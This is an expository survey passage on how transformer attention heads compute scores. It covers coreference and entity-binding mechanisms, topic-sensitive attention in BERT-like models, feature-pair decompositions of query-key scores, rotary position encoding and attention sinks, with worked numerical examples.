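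Dang and colleagues also studied two heads in layer 23 that influence whether the model continues with "them" or "her". At the final token, "at", these heads attend to "Mary" and "sister". They tested the heads by patching, which here means replacing an internal quantity with its value from an input that had "Mary and her bike" in place of "Mary and her sister". Patching the query at "at" did not affect the probability of "them", but patching the keys and values at "sister" reduced it sharply. So the key at "sister" seems to carry information about whether she and Mary form a suitable pair, and the query is much the same for a sister and a bike. The score also doesn't connect two coreferring expressions, because "at" refers to nothing and the model has not yet written the pronoun. Dang and colleagues are unsure whether these heads serve only coreference.

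*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) uses texts in which tracking reference leads to a different pronoun than shallower cues do. One text introduces a technician as "they" and then a customer as "she". Its last sentence is about the technician again and leaves a gap for the pronoun. A model will choose "they" if it reuses the technician's own pronoun, "she" if it repeats the latest pronoun, and "he" if it goes by the stereotype of a technician.

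In ten models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, a combination of these three tendencies predicted the probabilities of the three pronouns with a similarity of 0.915 to 0.995, where 1 is a perfect match. Trinley and colleagues conclude that the models rely mainly on recency and stereotype, because leaving both out usually worsened the prediction most. But the measure doesn't separate the tendencies sharply, since recency alone reached a similarity of at least 0.85 in every model.

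In some models, coreference depends heavily on a few heads. Setting the output of 11 heads in OLMo-2-1B to zero at the final token reduced accuracy from 94 to 16 per cent, while removing 11 random heads lowered it by about 7 points. Trinley and colleagues think these heads retrieve a pronoun that goes with "technician", whether that pronoun comes from the text or from the stereotype. If so, a high score from one of these heads doesn't show that the model has kept track of the person. Models also struggle in German, even though grammatical gender provides an extra cue. *GRUFF* (2026) reports that in the vast majority of their errors, models repeat the other person's pronoun.

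### Order tags and lookbacks

Besides finding the right antecedent, a model often has to connect an entity with its property. Researchers call this connection entity binding. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and asked what Ann loves, the model has to connect the "Ann" in the question with the earlier "Ann", and then with "pie". According to *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), models mark an entity and its property with the same abstract tag, a binding ID, and answer by finding the property whose tag matches the tag of the entity in the question.

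Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, investigated what such tags contain. They gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, and asked what one of them believes a container holds. On their account, the model tags each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind, and then matches tags in what they call a lookback:

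1. The model copies the tags for a character and a container to the token for the drink. This copy is the address, and attention heads compute a key from it.
2. When the question names a character and a container, the model copies their tags to the final token. This copy is the pointer, and heads compute a query from it.
3. Query and key have a high dot product when the tags agree, so the head passes on what is stored beside the address, which is the drink's own tag.
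4. The model uses the drink's tag as a new pointer and retrieves the word for the drink in the same way.

The clearest experiment by Prakash and colleagues uses two stories. In one, the drinks are beer and then coffee, and the right answer is "coffee". In the other, the right answer is "tea", which is the first drink. They copied the final token's vector from the tea story into the coffee story. At layers 34 to 52, this made the model consistently answer "beer", the first drink in the coffee story. The vector must therefore have carried something like "the first drink" rather than the word "tea". After layer 56, the same patch gave "tea" in all 80 test cases, so by then the model had retrieved the word.

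If this account is right, the final token, a colon, attends to "beer" because both carry the tag "first". The evidence is indirect, since the experiments replaced residual-stream vectors or parts of them and did not measure attention scores.

### Places, names and pointers

An order tag is enough to find the right character when there are only two. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on lists of up to 20 groups such as "Ann loves ale". The aim was to find out whether the final token's vector specifies the group's place in the list, the name in the question, or the answer token itself.

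Two texts distinguish these possibilities. The original is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" The second is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied the final token's vector from the second text into the original, at the last layer before the model retrieves its answer.

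| What the vector specifies | Value copied from the other text | Resulting answer in the original |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the list | Second group | "jam" |
| Name in the question | Ann | "ale" |
| Answer token | "pie" | "pie" |

In Gemma 2 2B with 20 groups, position alone determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers, and many others came from neighbouring groups. Names and direct pointers to the answer mattered more there. A formula combining all three predicted the model's probabilities with a similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.44 for a formula that used only the exact position. Part of that gap comes from treating position as exact, since a position-only formula that spread the probability over nearby positions reached between 0.69 and 0.84.

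Word order affects which matches are possible. To answer "What does Ann love?", a query for "Ann" can match the key of "ale", because the vector for "ale" can contain the name "Ann", which comes before it. For "Who loves ale?", a query for "ale" can't match the key of "Ann" in the same way, because the causal mask keeps information about later words out of the vector for "Ann". Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that the vector for "ale" instead holds a pointer back to "Ann", which the model retrieves and uses to find "Ann".

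They supported this with a knockout, an experiment that blocks attention between chosen tokens. When the answer came first in its group, they blocked attention in layers 8 to 12 from the entity in the question to its earlier mention and to the token just after that mention, and accuracy fell to 6 per cent. When the answer came later in its group, they blocked attention in every layer from the entity in the question to all entities in the text, and accuracy was still 90 per cent. So the model needs attention between the two coreferring mentions when the answer comes first in its group, but hardly needs it when the answer comes later.

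Patching queries and keys separately gives more direct evidence about what they match on. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) reports such an experiment on a model that reads letters inside shapes in a picture. When the experimenters replaced the queries of eight heads with queries from a run with a question about a heart, the model named the letter inside the heart in its own picture in 81.0 per cent of cases. The queries therefore specified the kind of shape. When the experimenters replaced the keys as well, the model named the letter that the other run's pointer picked out in 95.0 per cent of cases.

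### Whether an order tag can stand for an entity

Suppose a head connects Carla with her drink only because both carry the tag "second". The score could still represent identity, because a tag that records order can also stand for a person. A cloakroom ticket may be numbered 2 because its coat arrived second, but the number still matches the coat to its owner. To find out whether the tag stands for Carla, we can test whether it stays with her when the text mentions her again, in a different place or under a different description.

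*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) provides some evidence that it does. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, Dai and colleagues found directions in the residual stream that encode two numbers for each property. The first number gives the order in which the text introduced the property's entity, and the second gives the order in which it introduced the relation between them. For example, if a text says where Sean and then Jose were born and now live, Jose's current city has the numbers 2 and 2, because Jose is the second entity and living in a city is the second relation. Moving a vector along these directions changed the model's answer to the one with the corresponding numbers. When Dai and colleagues shuffled the properties of later entities, the relation numbers still largely followed the order in which the text had introduced the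 relations.

One of their tests comes close to testing coreference between phrases that share no words. The text places a nurse in Singapore and a CEO in Canada. Two later sentences describe "the person living in Singapore" as male and "the person living in Canada" as female. From the vector for "female", they could tell which person it described with 95 per cent accuracy in texts that fit gender stereotypes and 94 per cent in texts that went against them. So the tag seems to carry over from "the CEO" to "the person living in Canada".

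The repeated word "Canada" may have helped, however. The two people in this example also appear in the same order both times, so "second" could mean the CEO or the second item in the latest pair. Reversing the last two sentences would distinguish these readings. "Female" should keep the tag "second" if the tag belongs to the CEO, but get "first" if the tag marks a place in the latest pair.

The answer affects what a score based on these tags could represent. If the tags stay with people, a high score between two mentions with the same tag could represent that they corefer. The score would be wrong if it linked a question about one person to a mention of another, and later layers then used the wrong person's property. If the tags mark only places in the text, the same score would represent something like "the item in second place", and it could be correct even when the model gives the wrong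 person's drink. A head could have a high hit rate for coreference in either case, so the hit rate alone doesn't show what its scores represent.

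## Testing for shared topic

"Tiger" and "panther" share a topic, animals, in almost any text that contains both. Like coreference, sharing a topic has no direction. But it usually depends on the words alone, so the two words share a topic whether the tiger punched the panther or the panther punched the tiger.

*How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure* (Li, Li and Risteski, 2023) derives mathematically what a very small transformer should learn from text organised by topic, rather than searching trained models for heads that match annotations. It then compares the results with BERT and similar models.

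### Topic models

A topic model describes statistically which words occur together in documents. Each topic is a probability distribution over words, so an animal topic gives a high probability to "frog" and "lizard", and a mathematics topic to "algebra" and "calculus". The model draws a few topics for each document, then generates each word by picking one of these topics and drawing a word from it. Word order does not matter. The standard version is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA). Researchers usually start with a collection of real texts and use LDA to estimate the topics.

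For their proofs, Li and colleagues used a simplified version with T topics. Each topic has v words, and no word belongs to two topics. A document draws τ topics and uses all their words equally often. With 10 topics of 10 words each, a document about two topics contains 20 of the 100 words in the vocabulary, and each of those 20 words makes up 5 per cent of the text.

### What a one-layer model learns

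The model has one layer with one head and learns to predict hidden words, as BERT does. Training selects 15 per cent of the words for prediction, replaces 80 per cent of these with a mask token and 10 per cent with a random word, and leaves the rest unchanged. The proofs assume squared error and infinitely long documents, in which word frequencies match their probabilities exactly. Li and colleagues also removed the residual connection, so the head's output replaces the token's vector instead of adding to it.

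The analysis covers two extreme cases. In the first, every token attends equally to all tokens, and only the embeddings, the vectors that represent words, are trained. The best embeddings then have larger inner products, on average, between words of the same topic than between words of different topics. The same-topic average includes each word's inner product with itself, so the theorem also allows a solution in which "frog" is similar only to itself, and no closer to "lizard" than to "algebra".

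In the second case, the embeddings are fixed one-hot vectors, which have a 1 in the word's own place and 0 everywhere else, so no two embeddings are similar. Attention is again uniform at first, and training changes only the value matrix W_V. Its entry in row i and column j is how much each occurrence of word j adds to the model's estimate for word i. With a very small penalty on large parameters, the best matrix has one number for all pairs of words from the same topic and a smaller number for all other pairs. For 10 topics of 10 words, these numbers are 0.108 and −0.008. Each "frog" in the text then raises the estimates for "frog", "toad" and "lizard" equally and slightly lowers the estimate for "algebra", so the model in effect counts the words from each topic.

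Li and colleagues then fixed the value matrix in this form and asked which attention weights would minimise the error. Suppose a token gives weight c to a word from another topic, αc to a different word from its own topic, and βc to another occurrence of the same word. They proved that the best weights satisfy

((v − 1)α + β) / v > λ(τ − 1)

where λ is about 0.58 for the masking rates above. The proof assumes that the number of topics is very large, both in each document and overall, and that each document contains only a small fraction of them. Attention within a topic should then be higher on average than attention between topics.

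The proof also shows that higher same-topic attention helps at positions where training left the original word in place, because other words from its topic support the right answer. It does harm where a random word replaced the original. In this model, a mask token has no topic, so it can't give more attention to words that share one with it. The result therefore doesn't apply to mask tokens, which make up four fifths of the positions to be predicted.

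The theorem also bounds only the average of α and β. With 10 words per topic, α = 0.5 and β = 100 give the same average, 10.45, as α = β = 10.45. With the first pair of values, "frog" gives less attention to "lizard" than to "algebra". Both pairs give the same error because this value matrix gives all words in a topic the same value vector.

### The same task with the opposite pattern

Without the penalty on large parameters, training often produces a diagonal value matrix instead of one with blocks, so each word adds only to the estimate for itself. The table gives average attention weights, in per cent, from models trained on LDA text with the same optimiser and learning rate.

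| Value matrix after training | Same word | Other words of the same topic | Words of other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks by topic | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Diagonal | 9.18 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

With a diagonal matrix, words gave less attention to other words of their own topic than to words of different topics. Li and colleagues averaged the diagonal figures over the seven runs out of ten in which the pattern was clear. A second theorem covers this case and requires attention to other words of the same topic to be well below attention to the same word. The two kinds of model learned from text with the same topic structure, so whether scores are higher within topics depends on what the head does with the words it attends to, as well as on the structure of the text.

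For the block pattern, Li and colleagues say that under most training settings, same-word attention was higher than attention to other words of the same topic or to words of other topics. Their figures show this for only one of five settings. In all five, attention to other words of the same topic exceeded attention to words of other topics.

### Why the value parameters move first

The proofs analyze the value matrix and the attention weights one after the other, although in practice they are trained together. Li and colleagues defend this with a training run that started all the parameters near zero and let them all change. For about the first 400 steps, the value matrix grew while the query and key matrices stayed close to zero. From about step 400 to step 1,000, the query and key matrices grew and the size of the value matrix levelled off.

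The gradient for the key parameters contains the query parameters as a factor, and vice versa, so both gradients are tiny if both sets of parameters start near zero. The gradient for the value parameters instead contains the attention weights, which sum to 1 from the start. Agarwal and colleagues showed that the gradient for a score also contains the factor v_j − o_i, which is near zero until the values have grown.

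A four-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia went through roughly the same stages in its first 400 training steps. But the pattern depends on the starting parameters and the learning rate, and it usually isn't visible with common default settings.

Later theoretical work drops some of the simplifications. *Training Dynamics of Transformers to Recognize Word Co-occurrence via Gradient Flow Analysis* (Yang, Wang and Kailkhura, 2024) studies query, key and value matrices trained together from random starting values to detect whether two particular words both occur. It also finds that training divides into two phases. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) analyses models with residual connections and several layers, trained on natural text. In its approximate formulas, after s steps with learning rate η, the value matrix is proportional to (sη)²/2 and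 the product of the query and key matrices is proportional to about (sη)⁴/8. When sη is 0.05, the two factors are 0.00125 and 0.0000008, so the value matrix again changes first. This analysis also assumes very small starting parameters.

If the values come first, scores rise between words on the same topic because the value matrix already sorts words by topic. This would explain why a diagonal value matrix leads to a different pattern of scores.

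### BERT and other pretrained models

Li and colleagues also fitted an LDA model with 100 topics to a sample of Wikipedia and measured attention in five pretrained models. They removed common function words and kept only the most probable words of each topic. For BERT, this left about 15 words per topic under the strictest setting and about 60 under the loosest. They rescaled all weights to a sentence length of 100 because longer sentences tend to contain more topics and have lower average weights. The table shows the average weight between different words of the same topic, divided by the average weight between words of different topics.

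| Model | Strictest setting | Loosest setting | Strictest, words may have several topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.32 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| ALBERT | 1.33 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| BART | 1.35 | 1.23 | 1.27 |
| RoBERTa | 1.40 | 1.22 | 1.19 |
| ELECTRA | 2.14 | 1.95 | 1.70 |
| BERT with random parameters | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Training produces the preference, since the random model has none. The preference is small in most of the models. A ratio of 1.32 between two weights in the same row corresponds to a score difference of only 0.28. But these ratios are averages over whole models, and the preference could be concentrated in a few specialised heads. BERT would have the same ratio if one head in twenty gave same-topic words about seven times as much attention as other words and the remaining heads had no preference.

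Li and colleagues corrected for sentence length but not for the distance between words. Words on the same topic may tend to be close together, as in "chess player", and many trained heads favour nearby words, so distance could explain an apparent effect of topic. Comparison with the random model can't rule this out, because that model hasn't learned to favour nearby words. Comparing same-topic and different-topic pairs at equal distances would rule it out.

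Co-occurrence is another possible explanation. Li and colleagues picked the 105 word pairs that occur together most often in Wikipedia. In BERT, these pairs had an average attention weight of 0.75 per cent, compared with 0.66 per cent for same-topic pairs. But their embeddings were less similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.32, compared with 0.47 for same-topic pairs. Li and colleagues conjecture that simple co-occurrence counts can't fully explain either result. The evidence for this is much better for embeddings than for attention, since the pairs that co-occur most also had the higher average attention weight.

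The test also keeps only words with a single topic, which leaves out words such as "cricket", whose topic depends on the text. For the remaining words, a fixed list of associated word pairs would do as well as sensitivity to the text's topic. The topics come from LDA, and the model may divide up its texts differently. *Deep de Finetti* (2023) raises this problem for its own finding that one can decode a document's topics from a language model's embeddings.

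### Similarity and relations

Suppose each token's vector has one component per topic, and a head's score is the dot product of two such vectors. "Tiger" and "panther" then get a high score because each is an animal word on its own. We could find matching pairs by labeling every word with its topic in advance, but we couldn't find the subject of "punched" this way, because "tiger" is the subject in some sentences and the object in others. A high score between words of the same topic may therefore measure how similar their vectors are without representing any relation between the words in the sentence.

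Sharing a topic is a relation, but an attention score represents it only if later steps use the score as a sign that the topics match. In Li and colleagues' block model, the value matrix already directs each word's contribution to its own topic. The score only makes some words count for more, so it could just as well represent how useful word j is for predicting the word at position i.

The query and key parameters give some evidence about whether a head measures similarity. One can split the matrix W = W_QᵀW_K into two parts:

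S = (W + Wᵀ)/2 and A = (W − Wᵀ)/2

S contributes the same amount to the score in both directions, while A's contribution changes sign. In the earlier example, where W has rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), S contributes 0.5 in both directions. A contributes 0.5 when "punched" attends to "tiger" and −0.5 when "tiger" attends to "punched", so the scores are 1 and 0. A head can measure shared topic with S alone, but it also needs A to distinguish a verb from its subject.

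In *The underlying structures of self-attention*, Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025) compared the sizes of these two parts in many pretrained models. W was more symmetric in encoder models such as BERT than in generative models such as GPT, Llama 3 and Mistral. They attribute this difference to the training task. When a model predicts hidden words from the context on both sides, each of two words can help to predict the other, so training changes W in a roughly symmetric way. When it predicts the next token, only the earlier word helps to predict the later one.

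Four of the five models in the topic experiment are encoders, and the fifth, BART, contains one. Their scores may therefore reflect similarity more than those of current generative models do. Saponati and colleagues found that in generative models a few columns of W are much larger than the rest, so a few components of the attended token's vector have an outsized effect on its score. That could be a preference for certain tokens, whichever token is attending, rather than a sign that the scores represent grammatical relations.

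### Whether the model needs topic in its scores

In the one-layer model, topic structure can appear in the embeddings, the value matrix or the attention weights. Li and colleagues found that training only the embeddings gave a slightly higher error than training everything. They also fixed the embeddings and trained only the value matrix, with the query and key matrices set to zero. This makes all scores zero and all attention weights equal, so the scores can't carry any information about topic, yet the error was again only slightly higher.

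Finding topic in a model's attention doesn't show that the model depends on it there, because embeddings also reflect topic. Under the strictest setting, the cosine similarity between BERT's embeddings is 1.21 times as high within topics as between them, and in ELECTRA the ratio is 5.98. Later layers could get a word's topic from its embedding without using any pattern in the attention scores.

But a model trained with topic-sensitive scores may have come to rely on them, even if it could have learned to do without them. Li and colleagues didn't test this. Doing so would require removing the difference between same-topic and different-topic scores in a trained model, without training it further, and checking whether its predictions drift off topic.

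### Evidence from larger models

There is little direct evidence that attention scores track topic. Most of it comes from one study of five models from 2018 to 2020, and nobody seems to have published the same comparison for a recent large generative model. Later studies of larger models measured related things.

*Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) approximated the output of each attention head in Mistral-7B by a few directions that each correspond to a word in the vocabulary. For one head, these words were "British", "American", "European", "German" and "English", and for another they included "Soviet", "Obama" and "Clinton". When the sign of the output was reversed in the eight heads most closely tied to country names, the model became noticeably worse at quiz questions whose answer was a country. Other questions were affected less, and reversing random heads had no significant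 effect. Some heads therefore specialise in a subject area. But the experiment left those heads' own attention weights unchanged, and a head could supply country names while its scores depend on grammar or position.

In *LLM as Attention-Informed NTM and Topic Modeling as long-input Generation* (2025), a language model writes out the topics of a text, and the method averages the attention from each topic's tokens to each word. It then subtracts each word's average over all topics, because a word's position and frequency also affect how much attention it gets. The resulting weights measure attention from the name of a topic to a word, so they aren't evidence about attention between two words of the same topic.

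Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez (2025), in *Dynamics of Spontaneous Topic Changes in Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention*, also study a one-layer model but define a topic differently, as a set of rankings of which tokens take priority after a given last token. They compare a model trained on one topic with a model trained on that topic and a second one. They prove that the two models never rank the tokens of a text on the first topic in opposite orders, although the model trained on both topics may rank some of them equally. They also gave GPT-4o, Llama-3.3, Claude-3.7 and DeepSeek-V3 the start of a scientific paper and extracts from either that paper alone or that paper and a second one. The models' continuations became more alike as the opening text got longer, which fits the theory's prediction that longer inputs make a change of topic less likely. This test compared only the models' output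 and didn't examine their attention scores.

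## Finding out why a score is high

A high hit rate doesn't show why a head gives subjects high scores. To find out, one can split a single score into parts and see which properties of the two tokens produce each part.

### A score as a sum over pairs of features

Suppose that each token's vector is a sum of directions, and that each direction carries one feature, such as being a noun. The receiving token's vector is then x_i = Σ_a f_a(i) u_a, where u_a is the direction for feature a and f_a(i) is the strength of that feature in token i. The other token's vector is x_j = Σ_b g_b(j) w_b. Putting both sums into the formula for the score gives

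s_ij = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j / √d_k = Σ_a Σ_b f_a(i) M_ab g_b(j)

where M_ab = u_aᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K w_b / √d_k. The strengths change from text to text, but M_ab depends only on the head's parameters and the two directions. It is the amount that features a and b together add to the score when both have strength 1.

In this example, the head is in an encoder, so "punched" can attend to both nouns. "Punched" has the feature "verb" with strength 1. "Tiger" has the features "noun" (1) and "precedes the verb" (0.5), and "panther" has only "noun" (1).

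| Pair of features | M | Added for "tiger" | Added for "panther" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb and noun | 1.2 | 1.2 × 1.0 = 1.2 | 1.2 × 1.0 = 1.2 |
| Verb and precedes the verb | 2.0 | 2.0 × 0.5 = 1.0 | 0 |
| Score | | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The scores differ by 1, so "tiger" gets 2.7 times the weight of "panther". Both get 1.2 for being nouns, so the whole difference comes from position. This head would have a high hit rate for subjects in ordinary English, but in "Into the ring stepped the tiger" it would score "ring" at 2.2 and the subject, "tiger", at 1.2. Position terms like this one may explain part of the hit rates of BERT's syntactic heads.

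In a real model, the known features never add up to the whole vector. They leave a constant part, the bias, and an error that varies by token. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes out the sum with its bias terms. Terms with the key bias add the same amount to every score in a row, so they don't change the attention weights. A key feature combined with the query bias does change them, because it raises the score of every token with that feature, whichever token is attending.

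The split also depends on the features we choose. We could describe the same two nouns with the features "noun before the verb" and "noun after the verb", with M equal to 2.2 and 1.2. The scores would be the same, but each would come from a single term. A researcher who saw only ordinary sentences might label the first feature "subject".

### Learning the pairs from attention weights

Wynrow and Sharkey (2024), in *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, searched for such pairs in three layers of GPT-2 small. Sparse dictionary learning finds a large set of directions such that each vector is approximately a sum of only a few of them. Applied to queries and keys separately, it wouldn't show which query features matter to which key features. It would also try to reproduce differences that have no effect, since a token whose score is far below the others gets almost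 no weight, however low its score is. Wynrow and Sharkey therefore trained their dictionaries to reproduce the attention weights:

1. For each layer, they trained one dictionary for queries and one for keys, each with 2,400 features. The training penalised any difference between the original attention weights and those computed from the reconstructed queries and keys. It also penalised using many features at once.
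2. They computed M for every query feature, key feature and head, which gives about 69 million numbers per layer.
3. They trained a mask that removes entries from this table, again penalising any change in the attention weights.

The mask removed more than 99.9 per cent of the table's entries, leaving between 25,000 and 51,000. That percentage makes the table look sparser than it is, because 80 to 95 per cent of the dictionary features had stopped being active. Wynrow and Sharkey estimate that the mask removed 80 to 90 per cent of the pairs of active features.

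With one layer's attention weights replaced by the reconstructed ones, GPT-2 kept almost all of the performance that it loses when that layer has no attention pattern. By this measure, the pairs account for nearly everything the weights do in these layers. They account for less of the scores, because the method is designed to leave out variation that the softmax removes. The measure is fairly lenient, since deleting one layer's attention pattern did little harm compared with deleting other components.

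Two heads in layer 10 were already known for attending to names. For both, the most active pair of query and key features included a key feature for names. One query feature that matched it was active on prepositions and conjunctions, and another on titles that a name should follow. The same head can give a name a high score for different reasons. Wynrow and Sharkey could not interpret many of the other features and pairs.

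### Tracing scores in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of sum to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They first trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that perform sparse dictionary learning, on the residual stream of every layer. For a given prompt, they traced which earlier features led to the model's answer and calculated how much each head contributed to each link between features. They then listed, in order of size, the feature-pair terms behind the scores of the most important heads.

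One prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The heads that carry "Sally" forward seem to combine two searches, one for any name and one for names of aunts and uncles. To test this, Kamath and colleagues removed the feature "name of an aunt or uncle" from the keys of "Sally" in those heads. The model then predicted generic aunts' names. With "Aunt Mary Sue", two terms contributed separately to the score. "Mary" in the query matched "token after Mary" in the key, and "name of an aunt or uncle" in the query matched the same feature in the key. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", were weak.

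Bias terms also mattered. In a multiple-choice question, the heads that attended to the right option had a large term pairing the query bias with the key feature "correct answer". These heads tend to attend to correct answers in general, and more strongly when the context calls for a choice.

The most relevant example for relational content is Kamath and colleagues' test of whether a banana is yellow. In what they call concordance heads, the features for "yellow" in the query and "banana" in the key raised the score, while "red" and "banana" lowered it. In discordance heads, the signs were reversed. A general preference for fruit words couldn't produce this pattern, because it would raise the score for both colours. The same heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23", so they seem to respond to whether two things fit together. The eigenvalues of W_QᵀW_K tended to be positive in the concordance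 heads and negative in the discordance heads, which supports this interpretation without depending on which features are chosen.

The feature pairs, bias terms and error terms add up exactly to the score. Kamath and colleagues don't report what share of scores the interpretable pairs cover on average, and in the multiple-choice case the error terms hid how the model had worked out which answer was correct. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that, for a prompt about opposites, five query-key pairs in late layers carried 80 per cent of the influence of the "large" features on the answer "small". This figure describes one link between features and an answer, and doesn't measure how much of any score the features explain.

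A list of terms for one score also leaves out the competition between tokens. If "tiger" has a score of 2.2, we also need the terms for "panther" to know why "tiger" got more weight. Kamath and colleagues can compute every token's terms, including negative ones, but have to look for the important suppressive terms by hand.

### Contrasting matched and unmatched keys

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from a feature chosen in advance and need no dictionary. They collect many queries and pair each with two keys, k⁺, which matches the query in the chosen feature, and k⁻, which doesn't. Ideally the two keys are alike in everything else. They then compute

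ΔC = E[q k⁺ᵀ] − E[q k⁻ᵀ]

where E is the average over the samples. Anything that the two keys have in common cancels out.

For example, suppose the query is (z, 1), where z is 1 for animals and −1 for vehicles, and each category occurs half the time. The matching key is (z, c) and the other key is (−z, c), where c is an unrelated property. The first average is a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, c̄), where c̄ is the mean of c, and the second has rows (−1, 0) and (0, c̄). Their difference has rows (2, 0) and (0, 0), so only the first component carries the category.

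In a real head, the relevant directions don't line up with single components. Lee and colleagues find them with a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of products, each of one query direction and one key direction. They keep just enough products to capture 99 per cent of the matrix's squared size, and call the number they keep the rank of the feature.

Lee and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B. Some heads in these models pick out the items in a list that belong to a requested category, such as fruits. For each of five categories, the rank was 1. They then swapped the category components of the keys of two items, such as a fruit and an animal. Much of the attention moved with the components, far more than when they swapped five random directions. But some attention stayed where it was, so these heads must use other features too.

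Other prompts list nine objects, each in a lettered box, and ask which box holds one of them. Lee and colleagues found two cues in the queries and keys, the object's place in the list and its name. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had already identified both cues by patching residual-stream vectors. Place usually had rank 2 or 3, and the name had rank 9 or 10. Swapping both sets of components moved most of the attention to a different box.

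One way to attribute a score is to split the query into a part for place, a part for name and a remainder, and multiply each by the keys. The three results add up to the score. In the example shown, name contributes more than place, and the remainder is still visible for each token. There is no reported average over many texts, so we don't yet know what share of a typical score the method explains. If the place and name directions overlap, the shares also depend on which part is removed first.

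The method can only confirm features that a researcher thinks of testing. Suppose we tested for subjecthood, with subjects as the matching keys and objects as the others. In ordinary English, subjects come before the verb and objects after it, so ΔC would contain "precedes the verb" along with any direction for being a subject. To isolate subjecthood, we would have to take both keys from the same position relative to the verb.

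A head's parameters also give a way to decompose the score without choosing features. The singular value decomposition of W_QᵀW_K splits the score into a sum of at most d_k terms, each a product of one number from each token. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) studies a small trained model and finds that, when only one pair of features is present, many terms contribute to the attended token's higher score early in training, but a single term explains it later. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) also looks for low-dimensional features that a model writes into tokens and later reads when computing attention.

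### Position inside the score

In the example with "tiger" and "panther", position was a feature of the token's vector. Most current models use rotary position encoding, which adds position only when a head compares two tokens. The model divides each query and key into pairs of components and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. It turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Turning two arrows by the same angle leaves their dot product unchanged, so the score depends only on the difference between the positions:

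s_ij = q_iᵀ R(j − i) k_j / √d_k

where R(j − i) is the rotation for a distance of j − i tokens.

Suppose the query of "punched" is (1, 0), and "tiger" and "panther" have exactly the same key, (3.146, 0.594). The articles are left out again, so "tiger" is one place before the verb and "panther" one place after it. Let the angle be 1 radian per token. Before scaling, the scores are

"tiger": 3.146 × cos 1 + 0.594 × sin 1 = 2.2

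"panther": 3.146 × cos 1 − 0.594 × sin 1 = 1.2

The scores are the same as before, but "tiger" now has no feature that "panther" lacks. Instead, the amount M_ab for a verb and a noun depends on the distance between them. Someone who looked for features in the two nouns' vectors would find only "noun" and could not explain why the scores differ.

Each pair of components turns at its own speed. If the angle were 0.001 radians per token, the two scores in the example would differ by only about 0.001. A head can therefore use fast pairs for position and slow pairs for features that matter at any distance. Recomputing a score with the same two vectors but other values of j − i shows how much of it comes from distance.

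Kamath and colleagues point out that their residual-stream features miss this kind of positional information. They also leave position out of their analysis of the "Aunt Sally" case, although it might matter if the text mentioned several aunts and the model had to pick the most recent one.

### Attention sinks

Some of the highest scores in trained models have no linguistic explanation. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found them while trying to run models on very long texts with limited memory. An obvious way to save memory is to keep only the keys and values of the most recent tokens. They tested this with Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between.

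| Tokens kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The latest 1,024 | 5,158 |
| The first 4 and the latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 linebreaks in place of the first 4, and the latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

The first four tokens were tens of thousands of tokens away by the end, and replacing them with linebreaks worked nearly as well, so their meaning can't have been what mattered. Xiao et al. found that heads throughout Llama-2-7B, beyond the first two layers, attended heavily to the first token, and named such tokens attention sinks. Clark et al. and Brunner et al. had already noticed something similar in BERT.

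Their explanation is that the softmax makes the weights in each row sum to 1, so a head must put weight somewhere even when no key matches the query. With a causal mask, the first token is visible to every later one, which makes it a convenient place for that weight.

We can add a sink to the first worked example, in which "tiger", "punched" and "panther" scored 2, 0 and 1. Suppose an opening token scores 5 and has the value (0, 0). It gets a weight of 0.930, and the output shrinks from (0.665, 0.245) to (0.046, 0.017), so the head now contributes almost nothing. If "tiger" were a much better match and scored 9, it would get 98 per cent of the weight. In such a head, a word has little effect unless it outscores the sink, even if it outscores all the other words.

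*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) measures how common sinks are by counting the heads that give the first token more than 0.3 of their weight on average. The table shows the percentage of such heads for three kinds of text.

| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0 | 70.3 | 62.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5 | 75.2 | 0.0 |
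| Llama 2 7B | 92.5 | 90.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.0 | 91.2 | 0.0 |

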